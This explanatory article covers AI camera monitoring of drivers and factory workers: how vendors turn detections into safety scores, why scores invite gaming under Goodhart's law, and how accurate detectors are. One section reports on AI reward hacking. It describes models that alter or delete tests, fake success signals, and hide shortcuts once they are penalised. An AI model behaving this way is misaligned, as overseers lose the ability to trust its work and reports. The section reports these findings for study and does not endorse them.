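# AI Workplace Monitoring: When Safety Scores Stand In for Safety, and How Workers Respond

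## How a workplace camera turns safety into a score

AI workplace monitoring is the use of cameras, sensors and software to record people at work and automatically label what they are doing. It is a recent form of electronic performance monitoring, which covers any use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. Early definitions of that broader term were mostly written with call centres in mind, according to *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021). A call-centre system counts calls, whereas a modern dashcam or factory camera feeds video to a computer-vision model, which attaches a label such as "distracted", "no helmet" or "bent too far".

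Many employers buy these systems for safety, which is hard to measure. The obvious measures are injuries and collisions, but these are rare, and safety staff call them lagging indicators because they are recorded after the harm. A white paper on computer vision from the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, gives a rate of 3.4 workplace deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. At that rate, a warehouse with 500 workers would average one death about every 59 years, so its managers could learn very little from ten years without one. This explains the interest in leading indicators, which are signs that come before harm, such as near misses or tailgating. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Industrial Safety Is Moving Beyond Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes industrial safety programmes moving towards these indicators, and cameras can record thousands of them.

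Once an employer rewards a leading indicator, such as distraction alerts per 100 routes, it becomes a proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity that people are paid or praised for in place of the real goal. Every safety score is a proxy objective. Objective misspecification occurs when the rewarded quantity differs from the goal in a way that matters once people or machines optimise it. A score that was a decent guide to danger can become a poor one once it decides a bonus.

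### From a glance to a bonus

An inward-facing dashcam might film a van driver looking down for six seconds at 30 mph, and a model would then label the clip. The vendor chooses what the label means. Motive, a US company that sells dashcams and fleet software, defines distraction in its help page *Safety Events* as looking down because of food, a drink, drowsiness or something else, and puts phone use in a separate category. The trigger is only that the driver looks down, so the reason for the glance is the first information lost.

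The next step is the trigger threshold, the level above which the system logs an event. Vendors set a default, which employers can change. According to Verizon Connect's *Configure AI dashcam detection parameters*, fleet managers decide when a behaviour is "serious enough to log". Motive's *Configurable options in Unsafe Behavior Detection Safety Settings* and the help pages of Samsara, another large US dashcam vendor, show a wide range of choices. The three companies' definitions of distraction differ in detail, but all start at 25 mph.

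| Vendor | Default duration | Durations an employer can choose | Distance covered at 25 mph before the default trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon Connect | 2 seconds | 2 to 10 seconds | 73 feet |
| Motive | 5 seconds | 5 to 60 seconds | 183 feet |
| Samsara | 9 seconds | 7, 9 or 13 seconds | 330 feet |

So the six-second glance counts as an event in a Verizon Connect or Motive fleet, but not in a Samsara fleet on default settings. An employer who set both of Motive's limits to their maximum would log only drivers who looked down for a full minute at 55 mph or more, while traveling over nine-tenths of a mile. Samsara also uploads at most two inattentive-driving events per driver per hour, because there are so many. Its in-cab audio alerts are off by default, so a driver may first hear of the glance from a manager.

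The system then assigns each event a severity. Motive's *What is Event Severity?* grades distraction by vehicle speed, with low under 30 mph, medium from 30 to 60, and high above 60. A glance away from the road at 28 mph outside a school therefore ranks below one at 65 mph on an empty motorway. Motive grades any braking above 8.77 mph per second as high severity, but even its most sensitive setting for light vehicles only logs a hard brake at 9.65. If the published bands apply to every class of vehicle, every hard brake that a van logs is high severity, and managers can't use the grade to tell one from another. Managers can change a severity by hand, and the software shows that they did.

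Then the arithmetic. Motive's *Safety Score* sets out the calculation, which runs over the latest four weeks and updates every Monday:

- event rate = (number of events ÷ miles driven) × 1,000, for each behaviour
- safety score = 100 − points lost across all behaviours

With a dual-facing camera, the default weights are 10 for phone use, 9 for tailgating, 7 for stop signs, 6 each for speeding and seat belts, 5 for distraction, 4 for hard braking, 2 for hard cornering and 1 for hard acceleration. They add up to 50, so the score runs from 50 to 100, and a driver who constantly looks down but does everything else perfectly should still score 95. Motive designed the weights to track collision risk, and employers can change them.

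Dividing by miles is meant to make drivers comparable, but it corrects only for distance. A city delivery driver meets far more stop signs, parked cars and pedestrians per thousand miles than a long-haul driver, so the city driver can get a worse score despite driving just as carefully. Samsara also lets employers switch on multipliers that make an event count for more in conditions such as bad weather or dense traffic. These can widen the gap, because the city driver would lose extra points for the same event.

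An employer can change the score by changing its settings, even if the driving stays the same. Motive warns that if a fleet stops capturing a behaviour, drivers receive all the points for it and the score "inflates". Another Motive help page, *How to configure your Safety Score*, cautions that changing the defaults may make the score worse at identifying drivers with a higher collision risk. New weights also change scores up to a year back, whereas new thresholds affect only future events. On a chart, a relaxed threshold therefore looks the same as better driving. To interpret a trend, any overseer (the employer's safety staff, a regulator, an insurer, a worker representative) needs the history of the settings as well as the scores.

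Vendors leave employers to decide how scores affect drivers' jobs. Motive lets each company set the score that earns a full bonus. Samsara advises employers never to base decisions about hiring, dismissal, pay or hours on scores alone. Verizon Connect asks managers not to use its scores to compare drivers, though it lists drivers from lowest score to highest by default. Employers are free to ignore this advice. Motive's drivers cannot dismiss an event themselves; at most they can review it in an app and wait for an administrator to reassign or dismiss it. A dismissed event stops counting towards the score, but the red whistle that marks a driver for coaching may stay beside the driver's name until the event drops out of the four-week window.

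### Three ways the score can fail

The most obvious problem is detection error, when the system is wrong about what happened. Samsara acknowledges false positives in its distraction detection and names hats, sunglasses, masks, poor light and hands on the face as causes. Its remedy is to have drivers take off their sunglasses, which may improve the data but make their driving worse when the sun is low. Posture software for factories can in principle make similar errors, and researchers have begun to check it against laboratory motion capture, as in *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of a commercial AI-powered ergonomic assessment system* (2026).

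In a proxy gap, by contrast, the system correctly records what happened, but the event is a poor guide to danger. Motive logs drowsiness when a driver yawns twice within two minutes at 5 mph or more, though the driver may be wide awake. Surfsight's *FAQs*, from another dashcam supplier, explain that a "Possible Fatigue" event needs only a long trip plus a distraction alert, and that the trip's length is not tied to a particular driver. If two drivers swap seats without ending the trip, the tired driver's hours can count toward a fatigue event for the fresh one. Hard braking is the classic case, since a driver who rightly stops sharply for a child still gets an event.

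One way to measure the gap between the score and actual safety is to check whether drivers with low scores later have more collisions. Verizon Connect reports that more than half of collisions involved drivers in the bottom quarter of the fleet by score, and that drivers below 85 were twice as likely as others to have a collision in the near future. This is evidence that the score carries some information about risk, but it comes from the vendor, which gives no sample size or period and doesn't say whether low scorers simply drove more. It also doesn't show what happens when drivers try to raise their scores, because a correlation found among people driving as they normally do may not hold once they do.

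That is where workers' responses come in. Gaming means changing behaviour to improve the score without improving what the score stands for. Displacement means that risk moves from measured behaviour to unmeasured behaviour. Vendors plainly expect some gaming, since both Motive and Verizon Connect log a covered camera as an event in its own right. Their published rules leave other openings:

- Motive defines a full stop as three seconds at 0 mph but logs a stop-sign violation only if the van's speed fails to drop below 6 mph. A driver can roll through at 5.
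- Motive logs at most two seat-belt events per vehicle per day. After the second, going unbelted costs nothing more.
- Motive's review team tags red-light running on events that the device has already generated for some other reason. A driver who glides through a red light to avoid a hard brake may leave no event at all.

The last would be a dangerous kind of displacement. The rules make these responses possible, but they don't show how often drivers choose them. Still, there are formal reasons to expect rewarded proxies to fail in this way, and drivers on a bonus have a strong incentive to learn where the thresholds are.

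Detection error, the proxy gap and gaming need different repairs. A better model reduces detection error but does not close the proxy gap, because it only counts yawns more accurately. Closing the gap takes a better choice of event or more context around it. Neither repair removes the incentive to game the score, which comes from the reward. Addressing that incentive means changing the pay scheme or checking the score against something drivers cannot easily influence.

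### What the cameras of 2026 measure

Vehicles are the most developed case, but the same process now happens in factories and warehouses. At Nissan's plant in Canton, Mississippi, cameras track workers' joints and body angles on the assembly line. Chi Amaechi, a Nissan process engineer, said in June that the safety goal is to show workers the proper angle to use so that they stay healthy and at work (PYMNTS, *Nissan Turns Factory AI Into a Comeback Strategy*). The system measures how far someone bends, how long they hold the position, and how far they depart from what Nissan calls the "golden cycle", its ideal order, timing and movement for each job. Tracking angles is a reasonable way to look for back strain, but it leaves out the weight in the worker's hands. A departure from the golden cycle may be a risky twist or just a slower way of fitting a part.

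Nissan says the technology has contributed to about $34 million in safety and health-related savings at Canton, according to Carscoops' *Nissan's AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk*. This is the company's own figure, and either fewer injuries or less expensive claims would raise it. As of August, Canton was the only Nissan plant with the system, and Smyrna, Tennessee, was next in line. An advantage of the system is that managers can respond by changing the workstation as well as by coaching the worker. Another manufacturer went further and linked its posture data only to the workstation, never to individual employees, Assembly Magazine reports, so its workers have no personal score and much less to game.

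The newest product for drivers of trucks and other heavy vehicles is a sensor meant to detect drowsiness earlier by tracking tiny eye movements. *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier* (Raczon, 2026) describes its launch in November by Teletrac Navman, a fleet-technology company. Eye movements are a more direct sign of sleepiness than a count of yawns, but they are still only an indirect measure of crash risk.

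Warehouses and building sites use cameras to check for protective equipment and to detect people who come too close to forklifts. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why AI Could Become Standard in Logistics Safety by 2030* (2026) treats the movement of workers, vehicles and machines as the risk that safety teams are trying to manage. The National Safety Council's white paper, which covers helmets and other protective equipment, is part of a programme that ultimately aims to eliminate the risk of death at work. The cameras measure much less than that. A camera can establish that a helmet is on a head or that a person is standing two metres from a truck, but not whether the racking is sound or the shift is so rushed that people cut across the forklift lane.

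Safety is also rarely the only purpose. Nissan first considered its cameras for training and manufacturing efficiency, and found the ergonomic use later. The Embassy of Good Science's *A case on workplaces equipped with AI tools for behavioral analysis* describes workplaces where the same systems raise safety alerts, optimise productivity, write reports and look for stress. Kalischko and Riedl call performance the main reason employers monitor electronically. Employers also have financial and legal reasons to monitor. PYMNTS points out that injuries bring workers' compensation costs and regulatory exposure, and dashcam footage can help a fleet defend against an insurance claim or lawsuit over a crash that the camera did not prevent.

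Whether the camera system works depends on its goal. If assembly times at Canton fell but back injuries stayed the same, the system would have met the production engineers' goal but not the safety team's.

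## Why a score can rise while safety falls

After the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit in 1971, economic relationships that had looked dependable broke down, especially those that officials had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart described the episode in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He had already drawn a general lesson at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant this as a humorous throwaway line. Most people now know Goodhart's law as the blunter claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

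Safety scores rely on a correlation between a measured behavior and crashes. Suppose that in an unmonitored fleet, van drivers who brake hard also crash more often, because both come from following too closely. The fleet then starts paying a bonus for few hard brakes. Some drivers leave longer gaps, as intended, but others run lights that have just turned red to avoid braking hard. The count falls for both groups, so a low count no longer identifies the careful drivers.

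### How the link breaks

Goodhart's remark gives no mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a single fleet.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest of the four problems regressional. A score is part skill and part luck, so the top scorers include lucky drivers as well as good ones. If luck accounts for half of the variation between drivers, someone 10 points above average this month should be about 5 above average next month without changing anything. The lowest scorers drift upwards for the same reason, so a manager who coaches only them will see an improvement whether or not the coaching worked. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats the problem as the easiest of the four to overcome,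 since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every imperfect measure has this problem.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a measure outside the range where anyone has checked that it tracks its goal. Ordinary drivers who glance away from the windscreen less often are probably more attentive, but a driver who has stopped glancing away entirely may no longer be checking the mirrors.

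In causal Goodhart, the employer's own action breaks the link between the score and safety. The simplest example is relaxing the threshold that triggers a recorded event, which raises the score without making driving safer. Speed limiters are a less obvious example. Tight schedules make drivers speed and also make them careless in other ways. If the fleet fits speed limiters, the speeding events disappear. The limiters may prevent some crashes, but drivers are still rushed, and the speeding count no longer shows which routes are scheduled too tightly.

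Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a warehouse pays a team bonus for wearing helmets, workers may put them on at the doorway where the camera hangs and take them off in the aisles.

The damage from selecting for high scores depends partly on how far a score can be from a driver's actual care. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. In a fleet, a very large gap usually means a driver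 is using a trick. If scores differ from real care only by small random amounts, the top scorers will still be mostly careful drivers. If a few drivers have found a way to log nothing, they will rank at the very top, and the harder the fleet selects for high scores, the larger their share of the drivers selected.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, stated a similar law in the 1970s, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably did so first. Campbell's law holds that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, and it took an outside evaluator to discover this. Another example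 was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed.

For workplace safety, distorting the activity is more serious than distorting the score. If a building site ranks its crews by how few near misses they report, it will soon get fewer reports. The score will then be wrong, and the site will also lose the warnings that would have led someone to fix a loose scaffold board.

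### Rewarding what is easy to see

Managers still reward the wrong things, although this problem has been documented for decades. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who were underpaid complained, but those who were overpaid mostly kept quiet, so new staff learned to pay out when in doubt. The company's annual pay rises also gave staff more reason to turn up on time than to do outstanding work. Outstanding staff got 5% and nearly everyone else got 4%, but anyone who was absent or late three times in six months got no rise.

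A camera has the same weakness as the complaint count, because it records only the kinds of error it can detect. Kerr lists four causes of such follies. Two of them, managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their emphasis on highly visible behaviour, apply well to cameras. A third is hypocrisy, since the rewarder is sometimes getting what it wanted all along. A fleet that bought dashcams to defend itself in court may not much care whether the score is a good guide to risk. Kerr allows that simple, quantifiable standards can succeed in highly predictable parts of an organisation, and putting on a forklift seat belt is a highly predictable task.

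Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that paying for a perfectly accurate measure can do harm even if nobody cheats. In their model, a worker's job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A reward makes the worker try harder, but it also moves the worker's attention towards the part that pays. Factory workers on piece rates may turn out more goods of worse quality, or neglect the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same idea to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though one would be easy to write. The homeowner can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the contractor would give those up to meet the deadline.

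### A worked example

A small version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. A van driver chooses how much measured care, x, and unmeasured care, y, to take. Measured care is whatever the camera scores, such as keeping eyes forward and braking gently. Unmeasured care might be walking round the van before reversing or refusing to drive when tired.

Care takes effort, and the cost of effort is ½(x² + y²) + γxy. The number γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1 here, sets how much the two kinds of care compete for the same time and attention. The driver also has a personal concern for safety, m, which applies equally to both kinds, and the employer pays a reward w for each unit of measured care. The driver therefore chooses x and y to maximise:

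(w + m)x + my − ½(x² + y²) − γxy

At the best choice, a little more of either kind of care would cost the driver exactly as much as it is worth. That gives two equations, w + m = x + γy and m = y + γx, and solving them gives:

- x = (w + m − γm) ÷ (1 − γ²)
- y = (m − γ(w + m)) ÷ (1 − γ²)

The reward raises measured care, x, and lowers unmeasured care, y. Whether the driver becomes safer depends on how much each kind matters, so let true safety be x + by, where b is the importance of unmeasured care relative to measured care. In the table, γ = 0.5 and m = 1.

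| Reward w | Score x | Unmeasured care y | Cost of effort to the driver | Safety if b = 1 | Safety if b = 2 | Safety if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The score triples in every case. If the two kinds of care matter equally, safety rises by half. If unmeasured care matters three times as much, safety falls by a quarter, and the employer cannot tell from the score which case applies. Effort is three times as burdensome for the driver at the bottom of the table as at the top, so a supervisor would see a better score and a harder-working employee. Every extra unit of x is real care, so the harm comes entirely from the displacement of unmeasured care, not from gaming.

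Each extra unit of reward raises measured care, x, by 1 ÷ (1 − γ²) and lowers unmeasured care, y, by γ ÷ (1 − γ²), so it changes safety by (1 − bγ) ÷ (1 − γ²). This is negative when b is greater than 1/γ. With γ at 0.5, extra reward lowers safety if unmeasured care matters more than twice as much as measured care. The threshold is five times with γ at 0.2 and about 1.1 times with γ at 0.9.

The driver's own concern, m, does not appear in the condition, but it determines the reward at which unmeasured care disappears. In the table, y reaches zero when the reward equals m, so for a driver who cared twice as much, it would reach zero at twice the reward. Beyond that point, more reward raises safety again because unmeasured care can't fall any further. When b = 3, though, the employer would have to pay 1.67 per unit to get back to the safety it had with no reward, and the driver's cost of effort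 would be more than five times what it was then.

In these terms, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is (1 − bγ) ÷ (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²)), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of random error in the score. The best reward is positive only when bγ is less than 1, which is the same condition as before. If γ = 0.5 and the score has no error, the best reward is 0.5 when b = 1 and −0.5 when b = 3. A negative reward would mean fining drivers for good scores. Drivers could easily avoid the fine by scoring badly on purpose, so in practice the best reward in that case would be zero.

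Error in the score appears only in the denominator of the formula for the best reward. The denominator is always positive, so error can shrink the best reward but never change its sign. A fleet that installs a better detector therefore has reason to raise a bonus that was already a good idea, but the better detector does not fix a bonus that was doing harm through displacement.

### What the example leaves out

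The example assumes that drivers know exactly what the camera rewards and respond smoothly. Real systems have trigger thresholds, so shortening a four-second glance to three seconds doesn't improve a driver's score if the limit is five. The example also leaves out faking. If drivers could raise x without taking more care, the score would overstate safety even where b is small.

A more questionable assumption is that monitoring does not change the driver's own concern for safety, m. Suppose the driver resents the camera and m falls from 1 to 0.5, while the reward is 0.5. The score still rises from 0.67 to 1, but unmeasured care drops to zero. Safety then falls from 1.33 to 1 even when both kinds of care matter equally, a case where the basic model predicts a gain. If good coaching instead raised m to 1.5 with the same reward, safety in the b = 3 case would rise from 2.67 to 3.67. Kerr observes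 that some employees care about doing their job well without any formal reward, and that an employer who benefits from this is only a "fortunate bystander". An employer who monitors can strengthen or weaken that care.

In the model, a rewarded score should make work safer in two situations. The first is when the measured behaviour accounts for most of the danger, so b is small. This is probably true of a camera that detects drivers holding a phone at 60 mph, at least for collisions. The second is when the two kinds of care hardly compete, or even help each other. Fastening a seat belt takes a second and almost no attention. A driver who leaves a longer gap brakes more gently and also has more time to notice a cyclist, so γ is negative and rewarding x also raises y.

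Employers can influence how much the two kinds of care compete. In another invented example, a driver with 190 stops to make has to choose between checking behind the van and keeping up, while one with 140 may have time for both. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. When nobody can measure the task, only the second is available. For a delivery company, that may mean a lower quota. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A warehouse could, for instance, have the racking inspected by someone who has no forklift score to protect.

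The theory can't supply b or γ, so it can't settle whether real monitoring helps or harms. An overseer can roughly estimate b from the share of past injuries that came from behaviour the score covers. Motive's default weights, for example, leave out reversing and stepping down from the cab into traffic. Workers' response has to be estimated from data. The US rule that made truck drivers log their hours electronically offers a national test, because it tightened checks on hours but not on speed. Field trials of cameras can show whether drivers learn to avoid the triggers.

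### The same problem in trained AI models

Researchers who train AI models call a similar failure reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes it as a model earning high reward without completing the intended task. In a typical set-up, a model gets a description of a real bug in a software project and is rewarded if its repair passes hidden tests. Passing the tests only approximates a correct repair, and models have found other ways to get the reward. They alter or delete tests, write code that recognises the test inputs, or exit early with a signal that reports success. Some try to find the official repair in the project files instead of working it out.

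The best models do this too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites 2025 reports in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some evidence suggests that optimising for reward makes it worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained with rewards (reinforcement learning), did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive because the comparison covers only one family of models under one test protocol.

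*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides the closest match to a safety score. It tested models in simple environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective, which corresponds to y in the driver example. Leading models earned a high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden objective, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. Both problems start with compression. Training reduces rich human values to a single reward or a pass mark, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes, and a fleet reduces four weeks of driving to one number.

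In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly to AI. They prove that an AI system with limited resources, trained on an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, will put too little effort into the aspects the evaluation misses. They call this a structural equilibrium that no fix to the reward can fully remove. But the proof compares the system's behaviour with the ideal, not with its behaviour under no evaluation, so it doesn't show that the evaluation makes things worse overall. In the first safety column of the table, for example, the reward distorts the driver's effort and still makes the driver safer.

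They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable AI would move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, and they name these stages after Goodhart and Campbell. Human workers can do both without reaching a capability threshold. For example, a driver can roll through a stop sign at 5 mph and cover the camera on the same day.

In AI training, the model being trained learns to game the objective, whereas in a monitored workplace the people being scored do it, and the vision model that labels the clips may stay the same. People are in some ways less dangerous optimisers than a model in training. They get far fewer attempts, since a Motive score updates only once a week, and they have a reason to care about real safety apart from any reward, because they are the ones in the van. But they also talk to each other, so a trick that one driver finds can spread to the whole depot.

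Changing what gets scored is a natural response in both fields. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science questions, conjectures that models take them because training rewards only the final answer, and suggests penalising a bad process as well. Workplace monitoring already scores the process, but those scores are proxies too. Penalising what people or models reveal about their methods may also lead them to reveal less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which penalising shortcuts that a model discussed openly reduced the discussion, while shortcuts it did not mention became more common. A fleet that deducts points when drivers report near misses should expect drivers to stop reporting them.

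## Tests of what the cameras detect

In the van driver example, the errors in the score were random. Real detectors make more errors with certain faces, in certain light and on crowded sites, so two equally careful workers can end up with different scores.

Researchers measure these errors by running a model on images that people have already labelled and counting how often its output matches the labels. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real events that the model detects. Specificity is the share of harmless moments that it does not log. Precision is the share of logged events that are real. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common real events are.

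### Eyes and faces

Many tests of driver cameras have asked where the driver was looking. Researchers divided the view from the driver's seat into zones, such as the road, the mirrors and the radio, and trained a model to name the zone from a picture of the face. Yang, Ridgeway and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring*, a review from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, collect results like these:

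| Drivers filmed | Gaze zones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 91.4% |
| 20, of whom 3 wore glasses | 17 | 92.8% |
| 20, of whom 9 wore glasses | 10 | 94.1% |
| 11 | 7 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 9 | 95% |
| 13, in various glasses, by day and night | 7 | 80.5% |

The tests used different cameras and zones, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Still, the lowest figure comes from the test with glasses and harsh lighting, which is probably the closest to conditions in a working van. The test with 11 drivers used 47,515 images, but successive frames of one face are almost identical, so it is much weaker evidence about other drivers than one might expect from the number of images. Another study in the review used 50,000 images of a single driver.

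In a much harder test, reported in *Beyond aggregate scores* (June 2026), Florez-Zela trained six small models to tell open eyes from closed ones, which is one part of a drowsiness alert, and tested them on people who were not in the training images. On infrared close-ups from the same collection, the models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives both classes equal weight. On 107,350 frames of 14 people filmed in more natural conditions, the scores fell to between 0.21 and 0.78. The worst model mistook 81% of open eyes for blinks.

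Part of that drop occurs because the first collection labels closed eyes and the second labels blinks. But the models also failed on altered versions of the original images. Mild noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, made two of the six models classify every open eye as closed. Only those two ran fast enough for live video on the small computer that Florez-Zela used. Blur and changes in brightness had less effect.

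After extra training on the new kind of image, the weakest model mistook far fewer open eyes for blinks (down 70 percentage points) but missed more real blinks (up 11 points). Missed closures are the more dangerous error in a drowsiness alert. Florez-Zela had decided in advance that a usable model must recognise at least half of each class under every kind of noise, blur and lighting tested, and none of the six models did.

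Distraction is harder to label than a closed eye. In *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection*, Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah (2025) trained three video models on five-second clips recorded in people's own vehicles. The models sorted the clips into six classes: hands off the wheel, head turned, using the radio, grooming, normal driving and stopped. The best model classified 55.3% of clips correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The models easily recognised a stopped vehicle, which doesn't help a safety manager, but often confused a turned head with grooming or using the radio. A vendor with millions of clips to train on may do better.

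*InCarEmo* (2026) found that a small model trained on its dataset recognised fatigue more accurately than two general-purpose AI models. The small model was 84.6% accurate, compared with 66.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 37.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both general-purpose models are now old, and current ones may well close the gap.

Glasses and lighting are recurring problems. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) describes a system that judges drowsiness from how far the eyelids open, and reports weaknesses in poor lighting, with reflective or dark glasses, and during large turns of the head. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) includes trials in moving vehicles because the road differs from the laboratory, but it reports only running speed and a qualitative judgement of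 stability from those trials.

### Helmets, vests and gloves

Helmets should be relatively easy to detect because they are large, often brightly coloured and always in roughly the same place. In *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones*, Do and Pham (2026) report precision above 97% for both heads with helmets and heads without. They used 8,289 photographs, of which 7,035 came from a public collection and 1,254 were phone selfies, and avoided pictures that were too blurry or distant. All but 20 of the selfies show a helmet, so a model could do well on them by learning to associate selfies with helmets.

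*Automated PPE compliance monitoring in industrial environments using deep learning-based detection* (López, Suárez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2025) tested a system at a working shipyard in Las Palmas. A camera on the office roof captured 227 images over several months, at different times of day, showing 1,277 workers. Every image has at least two workers close together, to make the test hard. The equipment detector had found 95% of helmets in close-up validation images, but the full system found 73% in the yard, although its training images included workers from the same shipyard company.

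The system was less accurate with smaller items. Its precision in the yard was 93% for helmets, 82% for vests, 59% for boots and 39% for gloves, so about six in ten of its glove detections were wrong. It also found only about half of the gloves that workers were wearing. A site that used it to fine people for bare hands could fine many who had gloves on.

Many of the missed helmets belonged to workers the system didn't detect at all. It missed 23% of the workers, and their helmets count as missed too. If workers in helmets were as easy to detect as the rest, the system found about 95% of the helmets on the people it did detect. Crowding therefore mostly caused the system to miss workers entirely, and only occasionally made a helmeted worker look bare-headed. As a result, a crew bunched together behind scaffolding could take off their helmets and hardly change the site's compliance score.

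The choice of software also matters. Two versions of an older detector found 36% and 40% of the workers in the yard, compared with 77% and 79% in their developers' own images. Overseers can't judge an accuracy figure in a brochure without knowing where the developers took the pictures.

Other studies of building sites consistently find lower accuracy when light varies, objects block the view or workers cluster, according to *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026). A National Safety Council white paper calls the technology accurate but warns that grainy footage from existing security cameras greatly weakens the detection of protective equipment.

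Larger datasets help with some detection problems. For *Deep Learning Enabled Computer Vision Model for Automated Safety Compliance*, Mohy, Bassioni and colleagues (2025) assembled 55,594 images in 28 categories. They chose the categories by analysing official US reports of severe injuries, which is a sensible way to decide what a camera should look for. But about 95% of the images came from the web, where someone had usually pointed the camera at the subject on purpose. Wall-mounted cameras don't have that advantage. The model reached a precision of 0.89, but scored 0.45 on a stricter measure that also requires the box around each object to fit closely.

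### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector can log mostly false events if the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 clips and the driver is distracted in 100 of them (1%). A detector with 95% sensitivity logs 95 of those 100. If it also has 95% specificity, it wrongly logs 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Of the 590 logged events, 95 are real, a precision of 16%.

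| Change to the example | Real events logged | False events logged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| Drivers are distracted in 5% of clips | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| A reviewer who is right 95% of the time checks each event | 90 | 25 | 78% |
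| A reviewer keeps every real event but also half the false ones | 95 | 248 | 28% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching the last few real cases. Vendors can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence the model needs before it logs anything. Do and Pham's helmet model had its best balance of precision and recall at a confidence threshold of 0.444. Its precision reached 100% at 0.911, but a threshold that high also means more missed detections.

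The same arithmetic applies to real test data. In Florez-Zela's natural footage, people were blinking in 4.2% of frames. The best model caught 90% of the blinks and mislabelled 5% of the open eyes, which are close to the rates in the example. It produced roughly 4,100 correct blinks and 5,400 false ones, a precision of 43%. This problem often doesn't show up in tests because the people who build test sets include plenty of examples of the rare class. The public images that Do and Pham used contain nearly twice as many pictures of bare heads as of helmets, a ratio few building sites would have.

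Phone use is probably more common than the 1% in the example. GHSA, the US association of state highway safety offices, cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which used data from drivers' own smartphones and found that they were actively using their phones during 2.4% of driving time. At that rate, the detector in the example would have a precision of 32% for phones if a fleet's clips sampled driving time evenly. The smartphone figures closely matched trends from roadside observation. This supports the national total but does not show that any one driver's events are right, because false alarms and misses can cancel out in a total.

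False alerts do not cancel out for the individual driver. If the 10,000 clips come from 100 drivers, with 100 clips each, a typical driver gets one real event and about five false alerts. A driver whose glasses reduce specificity to 90% gets about ten false alerts and will probably rank near the bottom of the fleet despite looking away no more than the others. Drivers who complain of constant false alerts may be monitored by a detector that did well in tests.

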